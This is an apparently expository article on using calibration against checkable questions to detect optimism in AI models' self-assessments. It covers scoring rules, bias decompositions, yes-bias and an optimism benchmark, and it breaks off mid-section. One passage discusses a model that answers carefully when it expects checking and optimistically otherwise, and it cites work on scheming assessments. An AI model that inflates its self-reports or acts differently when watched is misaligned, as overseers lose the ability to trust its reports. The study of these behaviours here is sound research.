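# Using calibration on checkable questions to detect optimism in an AI model's claims about itself

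## The problem and the proposed method

AI models increasingly report on themselves. A model that has written a program estimates how likely the program is to work, and a model about to take an action states whether the action is safe. Often nobody can check these self-assessments before someone has to act on them. One proposed remedy comes from the study of forecasting. An evaluator asks the model many questions with known answers, measures how much it overestimates the probability of good news, and uses that measurement to discount the claims that nobody can check.

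Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a case where this would help. A software engineer wants a coding agent (an AI model that reads files, edits them and runs commands on its own) to fix an error in a login service. Before the work begins, she asks a second agent, running on the same model, to estimate the chance of success, and it answers 72%. Partway through, another agent estimates 78%. Once the patch is finished, a reviewing agent calls it a correct and complete fix and estimates 92%. She then tells another agent to look for bugs. It reports minor concerns and estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

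If she has only those numbers to go on, she will deploy. Kaddour and colleagues call this kind of review the default wherever no independent check is available. If the estimates are good, a company could accept the high-scoring patches automatically and send the doubtful ones to a person, but this arrangement is dangerous otherwise.

### Forecasts, base rates and calibration

A claim that a patch is "92% likely to be correct" is a probability forecast, and a single failure does not refute it. If a forecaster gives 92% to a hundred patches and eight of them fail, the failure rate matches the forecast. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and judging it requires many forecasts. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims given 80% come true.

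Detecting optimism also requires the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Kaddour and colleagues ran their agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that mostly need changes to several files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them. Agents using the same model reviewed the finished patches and estimated their chance of success at 73% on average.

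The gap between those two figures is the signed bias. Write *p* for the stated probability of an outcome, and *o* for what happened, with 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The signed error on one question is *p* − *o*. Averaged over *n* questions it gives

signed bias = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*) = mean stated probability − observed frequency,

which for the patch reviews is 73 − 35 = +38 percentage points. The plus sign matters. A more common score, the expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into groups by stated probability and averages the size of the gap in each group, whichever way the gap runs. As Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, point out, a model with an error of 5 on that score could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. Nobody can correct a lean without knowing its direction.

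Calibration alone is not enough for choosing which patch to trust. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and answered 35% every time would have no signed bias on these tasks, but would be no help in that choice. Choosing requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to patches that work than to patches that fail.

### Why anyone wants the correction

Somebody usually notices when a login patch fails, but the people most interested in correcting AI self-assessments have larger jobs in mind. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers the point at which people hand AIs virtually all the work of building successor systems, keeping those successors safe and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt argues that these AIs need good judgement in areas where feedback is poor or absent, in addition to not plotting against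 their developers. Greenblatt would also like them to be calibrated across many domains, better than people if possible. Even an AI with no hidden aim could overrate its plan for a safe successor.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a safety assessment of a new AI might become overconfident. The assessment, made before release, estimates the probability that the AI is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose AI agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, together they make the risk look small. If all ten rely on one unexamined assumption about how models behave, they are much weaker evidence together, and the combined estimate is overconfident even though no single paper contains a mistake.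 In most fields, later work would expose the error. But this assessment is used to decide whether to release the AI, so the error may be exposed only after it has caused harm.

The AI safety researcher Tim Hua warned in early 2026 that overconfident AIs might, without any bad intent, build dangerous technology or design institutions that look sound but turn out disastrous. Hua added that even good tools for reading a model's internal states might miss the problem, because the model may not represent that it is overconfident.

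An AI needs to learn the outcomes of its decisions to correct its overconfidence, and the decisions that worry Greenblatt and Hua supply few outcomes. This weakens the obvious objection that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice it was too sure of itself after a few mistakes and adjust. The objection seems plausible where mistakes come to light quickly, although the coding agents of early 2026 were far from well calibrated even though programming has many automatic tests.

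### What "cannot be checked" covers

Some claims can never be checked against an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in tournaments for human forecasters. The questions that governments most want answered are often about the effect of a policy, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent, but nobody can observe the same population both with and without the mandate. An AI's claim that a rejected plan would have caused an accident is also uncheckable, because the plan was never carried out.

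Other claims can be checked only too late. Karger and colleagues give the example of deaths from pandemics over the next century. Users will find out much sooner whether a patch works, but only after the decision to deploy it. The claim that a patch is safe is harder to settle, because a break-in can refute it but a year without one makes it only somewhat more credible.

Other claims can be checked, but doing so would be slow or dangerous. Greenblatt expects that checking a long and conceptually messy research project could take people many months or several years, about as long as doing the project. Giving an AI control of a power grid to test whether it would misuse that control is dangerous because it might.

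If checking every claim would take too many resources, the evaluator can fully check a random sample and measure the bias in that kind of claim directly. If the answers come late, the evaluator can eventually use them to test whether an earlier correction was right, but a newer model may be in use by then. If the answers will never come, the evaluator can only infer the bias from other questions.

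An evaluator cannot always get a right answer by spending more money. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes AI safety research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Scoring a model against expert verdicts on such tasks measures its bias relative to the experts, who may also be biased.

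### Optimism, overconfidence and yes-bias

A stated probability can be too high for several reasons, and the right correction depends on the reason.

Optimism bias means overestimating the chance of good outcomes and underestimating the chance of bad ones. A model might give new restaurants a 70% chance of surviving three years when 50% do, and give surgical patients a 5% chance of infection when 10% get one. Both errors are optimistic, but the first is +20 percentage points and the second is −5, so they partly cancel if an evaluator averages them without marking which outcome was good.

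Scoring forecasts against actual outcomes also avoids comparisons with other people, which can make a group look optimistic when nobody is wrong. Much of the psychological evidence for human optimism comes from asking people whether a misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Suppose an illness strikes one person in twenty and everyone knows their own fate. Nineteen people will truthfully answer "less likely than average" and one will answer "more likely", so the group will look optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts in this method and found no remaining optimism.

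A model can be overconfident whether or not its claim is good news. A model that answers a hundred geography questions, states 95% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right is overconfident, and so is a pessimistic forecaster who gives each start-up a 99% chance of failing when 90% fail. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found researchers using the word for overestimating one's own performance, for overrating oneself relative to others, and for excessive precision in one's beliefs. The geography example is closest to excessive precision. Kaddour and colleagues use the word for the mean estimate minus the base rate, which measures overestimation of performance.

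Yes-bias is a tendency to overestimate whichever outcome the question makes the "yes" answer. A model with this bias might give 60% when asked whether a bill will pass and, in a separate conversation, 55% when asked whether the same bill will fail. Survey researchers call the human version acquiescence bias, and Braun (2025) looked for it in AI in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older-generation models, and all three overestimated the probability of "Yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. That figure is not evidence of optimism on its own, because "Yes" can mean a bad outcome, such as a war, as well as a good one, such as a cure. An evaluator also can't assume that every model leans towards yes, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over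 Probability Operators* (2026) reports a strong lean to yes in some models and to no in others.

The table gives the direction in which each bias would push the stated probability.

| Question, and the answer the model favours | Optimism bias | Overconfidence | Yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will my patch work? (yes) | up | up | up |
| Will my patch break the login service? (no) | down | down | up |
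| Will the drought get worse? (yes) | down | up | up |
| Will the drought end this year? (no) | up | down | up |

Yes-bias, optimism and overconfidence could each raise a model's confidence in "I will succeed", so we cannot tell from the engineer's 92% which of them is responsible. Asking instead whether the patch will fail exposes yes-bias. It does not separate optimism from overconfidence, because a model that expects its patch to work still favours the answer that is good news. Separating them requires a question like the ones about the drought, where the model favours an unwelcome answer.

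### The argument in premises

The method amounts to an argument with four premises.

1. An evaluator can measure the model's optimism bias on checkable questions, meaning questions whose true answers the evaluator has or will get.
2. The bias is a property of the model and not only of the questions.
3. The bias extends to the model's claims about itself.
4. The model does not answer differently when the evaluator can check.

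Conclusion: the evaluator can correct the target claim, the claim about itself that nobody can check when it is needed.

The crudest correction is to subtract the measured bias. If a model overestimates good outcomes by 20 points and gives 90% that its planned action is safe, the evaluator reads this as 70%. "Correcting a claim that cannot be checked" covers better methods, and "How the same inference is made with human experts" covers older practice. The premises can also hold only in part. If only the direction of the bias carries over to the model's claims about itself, the evaluator learns that 90% is too high but not what the corrected probability should be. That might still be reason enough to call in a human reviewer.

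Premise 1 is harder to establish than it sounds, because a signed bias mixes optimism with yes-bias, question difficulty and luck. The next three sections cover how to separate these sources of error, how to look for optimism without right answers, and what researchers have measured so far.

Premise 2 can fail for purely arithmetic reasons. A model that puts its chance of success at 73% on every task has a bias of +38 points on problems it solves 35% of the time and −17 points on problems it solves 90% of the time. A correction learned on the hard problems would lower its estimates on the easy ones, which are already too low. Moore and Healy describe a similar reversal in people, who overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence is a general trait, even in people. "Does a bias measured in one domain appear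 in another?" covers the evidence.

Hua thinks forecasting is a reasonable benchmark for overconfidence but is unsure about premise 3, and worries that skill at forecasting will not generalise to good calibration about one's own work. This worry seems fair, because a question about an election and a question about the soundness of one's own proof call for different evidence, and training may have rewarded a model for presenting its own work well without affecting its view of elections. Bowkis and colleagues raise a difficulty that more data of the same kind would not remove, which is that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. They suggest testing on stand-ins instead, using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, and finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. The measurements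 on models' own tasks bear on this premise, as does "What models say about their own conduct and safety".

Premise 4 concerns whether a model answers differently when a question looks like a test. A quiz question with a clear answer looks like one, but "is your plan safe?" may not. A model might answer the first carefully and the second too optimistically, either because it is hiding something or because training graded only the first kind of answer. Greenblatt recognises both possibilities, but assumes developers have dealt with them separately and then proposes tests of an AI's judgement. A method that relies on checkable questions cannot make that assumption, so the section "When the model can tell what will be checked" examines what happens without it.

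## Separating bias from other forecast errors

Suppose an AI model reviews 100 finished patches. It gives 50 of them a 90% chance of working, and 35 of those work. It gives the other 50 a 60% chance, and 20 of those work. The model's average estimate is 75% but only 55% of the patches work, so the signed bias is +20 percentage points.

The 20-point figure doesn't show how well the model tells sound patches from broken ones, whether its errors are larger on some patches than on others, or how much of the figure is due to luck. Even a real bias may not be optimism. Many of the tools for separating these effects come from weather forecasting, where people state a probability of rain and find out the next day whether it rained.

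### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that forecasters still use. It is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Among the 100 patches, the errors are −0.1 on 35 patches, +0.9 on 15, −0.4 on 20 and +0.6 on 30. Their squares add up to 26.5, so the Brier score is 0.265, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

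The squaring rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If errors were not squared, a forecaster who thought an event 60% likely would minimize their expected error by answering 100%.

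### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, split the Brier score into three parts in 1973. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group *k* holds a share *wₖ* of all the forecasts, its stated probability is *Pₖ*, and a fraction *fₖ* of its events happen. Write *f* for the fraction that happen overall. Inside each group the identity above holds with *fₖ* in place of *q*, so the average squared error is (*Pₖ* − *fₖ*)² + *fₖ*(1 − *fₖ*). Averaged over the groups, *fₖ*(1 − *fₖ*) equals *f*(1 − *f*) minus the spread of the *fₖ* around *f*. This gives

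Brier score = Σ *wₖ*(*Pₖ* − *fₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*fₖ* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so a well-calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. For the patches, the stated probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and the observed frequencies are 0.7 and 0.4. Both gaps are 0.20, so reliability is 0.20² = 0.04. Resolution measures how far each group's observed frequency is from the overall rate of 0.55. Both differ by 0.15, so resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. Uncertainty depends only on the patches and is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The total is 0.04 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.265.

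Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the terms a more practical meaning. If every 90% forecast is replaced with 70% and every 60% forecast with 40%, the frequencies that actually occurred, the Brier score falls from 0.265 to 0.225. This 0.04 improvement is the reliability term. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a forecast of 55% every time.

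Signed bias is part of Murphy's reliability term rather than a separate term. Reliability is the average squared gap, which equals the square of the average gap (the bias) plus the variance of the gaps. In the patch example, the gap is 0.20 in both groups, so the variance is zero, reliability is 0.20², and all of the model's miscalibration is bias. If the gaps had been 0.30 and 0.10, the bias would still be +0.20, but reliability would be 0.05, and subtracting 20 points from every estimate would still leave a gap in each group.

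*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time has the highest possible resolution. Its forecasts perfectly separate the events that happen from those that don't, even though it gives the first group a probability of 0% and the second 100%. The reliability term penalizes this error.

### Yates's decomposition

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, set out a version in which squared signed bias is a separate term. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the variance plus the square of the average. Apply that to the errors *p* − *o*. Their average square is the Brier score and their average is the signed bias, so

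Brier score = Var(*p* − *o*) + (signed bias)²

and, expanding the variance,

Brier score = Var(*o*) + Var(*p*) − 2 Cov(*p*, *o*) + (signed bias)².

Var(*o*) is Murphy's uncertainty term. Var(*p*) is how much the forecasts vary. The covariance is positive when higher forecasts go with events that happen. For the patches, the sum is 0.2475 + 0.0225 − 2 × 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.265.

This version works without grouping answers, which helps when a model answers 71% once and 73% the next time. An analyst has to pool such answers into bins to use Murphy's formula, and Siegert notes that its three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

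It looks strange that Var(*p*) counts against the forecaster, since forecasts that never vary are no use for choosing between patches. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, regroups the terms to remove the puzzle. With σ for a standard deviation,

Brier score = (σₚ − σₒ)² + 2(σₚσₒ − Cov(*p*, *o*)) + (signed bias)².

None of these terms can be negative, and all are zero for a perfect forecaster, whose probabilities vary as much as the outcomes do, rise and fall with them, and have the right average. For the patches, the terms are about 0.121, 0.104 and 0.04, so more of this model's error comes from its poor ability to tell which patches will work than from its bias.

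Yates's data show that a total score can reveal little about bias. Yates asked 38 people to forecast 20 college basketball games and scored each forecast as a probability that the home team would win. Home teams won 13 of the games, and on average people underestimated the home teams' chances by 14 percentage points. The best forecaster had a Brier score of 0.176 and a bias of −16 points, while the worst had a score of 0.369 and a bias of only −12 points. Most of the difference between their scores came from the covariance.

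*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports that squared bias made up only 2–9% of language models' mean squared error in a study with prediction markets. A bias of 5 percentage points adds 0.0025 to a Brier score. A developer could therefore improve a model's forecasting score substantially without changing its bias.

### Why the direction gets lost

Yates's bias term is squared, so the decomposition alone doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. The expected calibration error, Σ *wₖ*|*Pₖ* − *fₖ*| in Murphy's notation, doesn't show this either, because it takes absolute values.

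The three models in the table review the same 100 patches and sort them into the same two groups. In one group 70% of the patches work, and in the other 40% do.

| The model's error | Stated probabilities | Signed bias | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high in both groups | 90% and 60% | +20 points | 20 points | 0.265 |
| Too extreme | 90% and 20% | 0 | 20 points | 0.265 |
| Too low in both groups | 50% and 20% | −20 points | 20 points | 0.265 |

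Murphy's three terms are also identical in all three rows. Someone with only the ECE and the Brier score could not tell which of these models needed its estimates lowered.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports average confidence minus accuracy alongside the expected calibration error. Across its question sets, eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

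Chance also distorts the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to ten patches, often six or eight will work, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 11 points between the forecast and the share that work. These gaps add up across bins in the ECE because it ignores their sign, but they tend to cancel in the signed bias.

### Calibration intercept and slope

The model in the table that gives 90% and 20% has no signed bias, but it is clearly miscalibrated. A method from the statistician David Cox, published in 1958, describes its error with two numbers. It uses log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at a probability of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The analyst fits a line by logistic regression:

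logit(observed frequency) = α + β · logit(stated probability)

A calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. The stated probabilities are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too close to 50% if it is above 1. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the probabilities are too high throughout. Otherwise, the intercept measures bias only for forecasts of 50%, so analysts usually estimate overall bias by fixing the slope at 1 and refitting the intercept.

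The model that gives 90% and 20% has an intercept of 0.08 and a slope of 0.35. It has almost no bias around 50%, but its probabilities are much too extreme. The model that gives 90% and 60% has an intercept of −0.69 and a slope of 0.70. Its slope is below 1 even though its error is 20 points in both groups, because moving from 90% to 70% is a larger step in log-odds than moving from 60% to 40%. So all of this model's miscalibration is bias when measured in percentage points, but not when measured in log-odds. There seems to be no neutral way to choose between the scales, though subtracting 20 points from a stated probability of 10% would give a negative probability.

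Exaggeration can also be mistaken for bias. Suppose a model states 84% for events that happen 70% of the time and 16% for events that happen 30% of the time. Its intercept is 0 and its slope is 0.5, but its signed bias is +14 points on the likelier events and −14 on the less likely ones. An evaluator who used only one kind of question and looked only at the average would call the model optimistic or pessimistic depending on which kind they used.

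### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can do badly because it lacks relevant facts or because it reacts to irrelevant ones. Murphy's and Yates's terms don't cleanly separate these two faults. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) builds a statistical model of the forecaster to separate them.

A simple game illustrates the difference between information, noise and bias. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without more information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will answer 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These answers still average 25%, and they vary because of information. Another forecaster sees the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first toss. This forecaster's answers vary in the same way, but the variation is noise. A forecaster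 who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 36% before any toss, and that error is bias.

The full model assumes a hidden quantity *Z*\* behind each event, which adds up everything that bears on it. The event happens if *Z*\* is above zero. *Z*\* follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean μ\* that matches the base rate. The forecaster has an impression *Z* of this quantity, also normally distributed, with three parameters:

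- bias μ: the mean of *Z* is μ\* + μ
- information γ, from 0 to 1: the covariance of *Z* with *Z*\*
- noise δ: the variance of *Z* is γ + δ, so δ is the variation unrelated to the event

The forecaster then states the probability Φ(*Z*/√(1 − γ)), where Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a probability. The formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about both would correct for them, and their forecasts would look like those of an unbiased forecaster with less information.

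Satopää and colleagues argue that bias and noise are hard, perhaps impossible, to separate on a scale that stops at 0 and 1, because answers that are all pushed towards 1 have little room left to vary. They instead use a hidden scale with no endpoints. On a graph of observed frequency against stated probability, bias moves the whole curve up or down, while noise changes its slope.

Noise can also create a signed bias. In this model the average stated probability is Φ((μ\* + μ)/√(1 + δ)), so noise pulls the average towards 50%. Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For people working alone without training, they estimated μ\* at −0.89, μ at 0.46 and δ at 0.91. These estimates imply that the events happened about 19% of the time and the average forecast was about 38%. If the bias μ were zero and the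 noise δ unchanged, the average forecast would still be 26%. Yates's decomposition would count the 7-point gap between 26% and 19% as bias.

This matters for correcting AI models because random variation is fairly easy to reduce. An evaluator can ask the same question many times, average the answers on the hidden scale and convert the result back to a probability. If the signed bias shrinks, part of it came from noise. Averaging the percentages would not work as a test because it leaves the overall mean unchanged. Repetition also would not remove noise that recurs every time, such as when the model always gives weight to the same irrelevant detail.

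Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the model to AI forecasters. They trained copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on news questions and varied only the scoring rule that set the reward. A copy trained on the Brier score and a copy trained on a logarithmic score ended up with nearly equal Brier scores, 0.1648 and 0.1653. The researchers estimated that reducing bias helped both copies most, but that the Brier-trained copy gained more from information (3.7% of the untrained model's Brier score, against 1.3% for the other copy) and the log-trained copy gained more from lower noise (2.6% against 0.4%). These differences persisted when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

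The method has limitations. It assumes normal distributions and gives average parameters for a whole group of forecasters, and its bias term can't be interpreted until someone defines what "yes" stands for. In the tournament data, Satopää and colleagues rewrote the outcomes so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so their bias term, μ, measures overestimation of change. An evaluator who wants to measure optimism has to code the outcomes as good or bad.

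### Splitting optimism from yes-bias

Coding alone is not enough if all the questions ask about good outcomes, because a model that leans towards "yes" will then look optimistic. The evaluator also has to ask about bad ones. Suppose yes-bias raises every stated probability by *a*, while optimism raises the probability of good outcomes by *v* and lowers that of bad outcomes by the same amount. Then

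error on good outcomes = *a* + *v*

error on bad outcomes = *a* − *v*

so *a* is half the sum of the two errors and *v* is half their difference.

If a model overestimates the probability of good outcomes by 12 points and of bad ones by 4, its yes-bias *a* is 8 points and its optimism *v* is 4. An evaluator who measured only the 12 points and attributed them all to optimism would conclude that the model understates risks by 12 points. If the model then gave its plan a 10% chance of causing damage, the evaluator would correct that to 22%. But the model overestimates bad outcomes by 4 points, so the better correction is to 6%.

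The good and bad questions need to be comparable. If the good outcomes are all scientific breakthroughs and the bad ones are all wars, a difference in the errors might reflect the model's knowledge of science and war rather than optimism. The good outcomes also need to be balanced between those that require a change and those that require nothing to happen, or a tendency to overestimate change will affect *v*.

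The tidiest solution is to ask about the same task in two separate conversations, once for the chance of success and once for the chance of failure. Suppose the tasks succeed half the time, and the same model gives on average a 62% chance of success and a 54% chance of failure. These add up to 116%, and the excess of 16 points is 2*a*, which the evaluator can calculate without knowing how any task turned out. Taking 8 points off each leaves 54% and 46%. These are consistent with each other but still 4 points too favourable, an error the evaluator can measure only from the outcomes.

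This is a problem for Cho and Koshiyama's benchmark, which adds a model's probabilities of success and failure, subtracts 100 and treats a positive result as optimism. By the algebra here, that score is 2*a*, because *v* cancels out. The section "Tests of optimism that need no right answer" discusses what such a score can still show.

The split also assumes that yes-bias is equally strong on good and bad questions, and that forecasts have room to move up or down, which isn't true near 0% and 100%. Cox's regression avoids the second problem by working in log-odds. The analyst can add a variable equal to +1 for good outcomes and −1 for bad ones, and estimate yes-bias, optimism and exaggeration together. Telling optimism from overconfidence still requires questions on which the model favours the unwelcome answer, like the ones about the drought.

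### How many questions a measurement needs

The standard error of the signed bias measures how much it could vary by chance. It is the standard deviation of *p* − *o* divided by √*n*. Yates's formula gives Var(*p* − *o*) as the Brier score minus the squared bias, which for the patches is 0.265 − 0.04 = 0.225. The standard deviation is therefore 0.47, and the standard error over 100 patches is 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the +20-point bias runs from about 11 to 29 points.

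An evaluator would need about 350 questions to narrow that interval to 5 points either side. Even then, a true bias of 5 points would count as statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 700 questions. Better forecasters have smaller errors, so about 520 would be enough for models with Brier scores like those Turtel and colleagues report.

If half the questions concern good outcomes and half concern bad ones, separating *v* from *a* leaves *v* with the same standard error as a signed bias measured on all of them. But *v* may be small, and detecting four points of optimism would take about 1,100 questions.

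All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose an evaluator asks about the same party's chances in ten districts on one election night. If the polls were wrong, they were probably wrong in the same direction everywhere, so the ten results provide much less information than ten independent ones. When questions come in groups of *m* and errors within a group have a correlation ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 700 questions become nearly 2,000. Errors on questions about patches to the same codebase might also be correlated.

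Asking a model the same question again produces another forecast of the same outcome. Turtel and colleagues collected five answers to each of 965 questions, for a total of 4,825 forecasts. To calculate confidence intervals, they repeatedly drew random samples of questions, keeping the five answers to each question together. Treating all 4,825 forecasts as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow.

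Bias is harder to detect in forecasts of rare events. Suppose a model puts the chance that an action causes an incident at 0.5% and the true rate is 1%. The bias is only half a percentage point, but the model is understating the risk by half. An 80% chance of detecting that bias would require roughly 3,000 resolved cases, of which about 30 would be incidents. Many safety claims probably concern events this rare, and a few hundred trivia questions can't substitute for the resolved cases needed to test them.

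Some designs avoid the randomness of single outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama report confidence intervals of only 2 to 3 points either side from 60 scenarios, because their score doesn't use outcomes. Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test doesn't depend on single outcomes either, but it still has a correct answer to score against. The researchers ask a model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, then to state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They compare that probability with the one in US life tables, so the score doesn't depend on when any particular person dies.

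### Difficulty of the question set

A bias measured on a large sample of independent questions is still specific to those questions. Brier scores also depend on which cases are forecast. Yates describes two diagnosticians who estimate whether patients have a disease. Diagnostician A has a Brier score of 0.13 and Diagnostician B has 0.23, where lower is better. But 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's. Always answering with the base rate would score 0.09 on A's patients and 0.2475 on B's, so A did worse than this simple method and B did better.

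Subtracting the uncertainty term corrects the comparison of Brier scores, but no similar correction exists for signed bias, which rises on harder tasks unless the model lowers its estimates of success to match. Language models often do not lower them enough, and Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. A report that a model has a bias of +20 points should therefore include its success rate and, preferably, the bias at several levels of difficulty.

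The evaluator also has to measure difficulty by something other than the model's own failures. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to every task and succeeds on 70% of them, labeling the tasks it failed "hard" produces a signed bias of +70 points on hard tasks. A benchmark made by keeping questions that earlier models got wrong could have a milder form of this problem if the new model makes similar mistakes. LifeEval avoids the problem because its difficulty comes from the life tables, so a guess within 20 years is easier than a guess within one, whatever the model answers.

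Evaluators can measure difficulty this way only where they have an outside standard. For a target claim, such as a model's estimate that its plan for a safe successor will work, nobody knows how often similar plans succeed. An evaluator who knew that rate could use it directly and would need the correction much less.

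## Tests of optimism that need no right answer

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%, so an evaluator can tell before the election that at least one forecast is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* to show that the contradiction doesn't reveal which forecast to change. Both forecasts are wrong if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but only the second is wrong if they are 40% and 30%.

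Tests that need no right answer are attractive because an evaluator could apply them directly to a target claim. For example, the evaluator might ask a model how likely its plan is to be safe and, separately, how likely it is to be unsafe. If the two answers add up to 120%, they are inconsistent.

A model can be optimistic and still give consistent answers. If it says a plan has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of being unsafe, its answers obey the laws of probability, even if the true chance that the plan is safe is 70%. Those laws hold for every probability distribution, including one that gives too much weight to good outcomes. A model that draws all its answers from one such distribution will therefore pass any test of whether those answers are consistent.

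### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama tried to measure optimism with pairs of opposite questions. They wrote 60 short scenarios about academic life, business, everyday matters, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics less familiar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate query, the probability that the student does not. The scenarios have no right answers, though the researchers wrote them so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%.

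Write *s*⁺ for the estimate of success and *s*⁻ for the estimate of failure, both in percent. The benchmark's score is

Skew = *s*⁺ − (100 − *s*⁻),

averaged over the scenarios. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models they tested, 14 scored above zero, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The two exceptions were both from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

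Fifteen control questions included the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model used the stated figure, and the average offset was zero. The models could therefore handle opposite questions correctly when they didn't have to judge the probability themselves.

The scores also look stable for each model. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation of Skew was 7.2 points between models but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Differences between models accounted for 35.3% of the variance in Skew, differences between scenarios for 24.2% and differences between the six subject areas for 3.7%. An appendix gives 38.6%, 20.0% and 1.4% for a slightly larger set of answers. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias is mainly a property of the model, which would support premise 2 of the argument for correcting self-assessments. But in both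 analyses, differences between models accounted for less than 40% of the variance.

To find out where the bias comes from, they compared 11 open models before and after post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a chat assistant. Post-training lowered Skew in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four of Meta's Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. In Google's small Gemma-2-2b, Skew rose from −17.5 to +36.0. Some of the figures from before post-training are less reliable, because at that stage two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and a Mistral model only 11% of the time.

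They also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama take this to mean that the warning removed about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0.

### What Skew measures

Without the brackets, the formula is *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ − 100. Swapping success and failure doesn't change its value, but a measure of optimism should change sign.

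Skew equals 2*a*, where *a* is yes-bias, because optimism *v* raises one estimate as much as it lowers the other. In a scenario with an even chance of success, a model that answers 80% for success and 20% for failure is very optimistic, and one that answers 20% and 80% is very pessimistic, but both have a Skew of 0. A model that answers 60% to both questions favours neither outcome, but its Skew is +20.

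Two of Cho and Koshiyama's examples have the same problem. GPT-5.4 gave the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. They call this response pessimistic because it scores −8, although it rates passing as much more likely than failing. The model in their abstract gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which would score −15.

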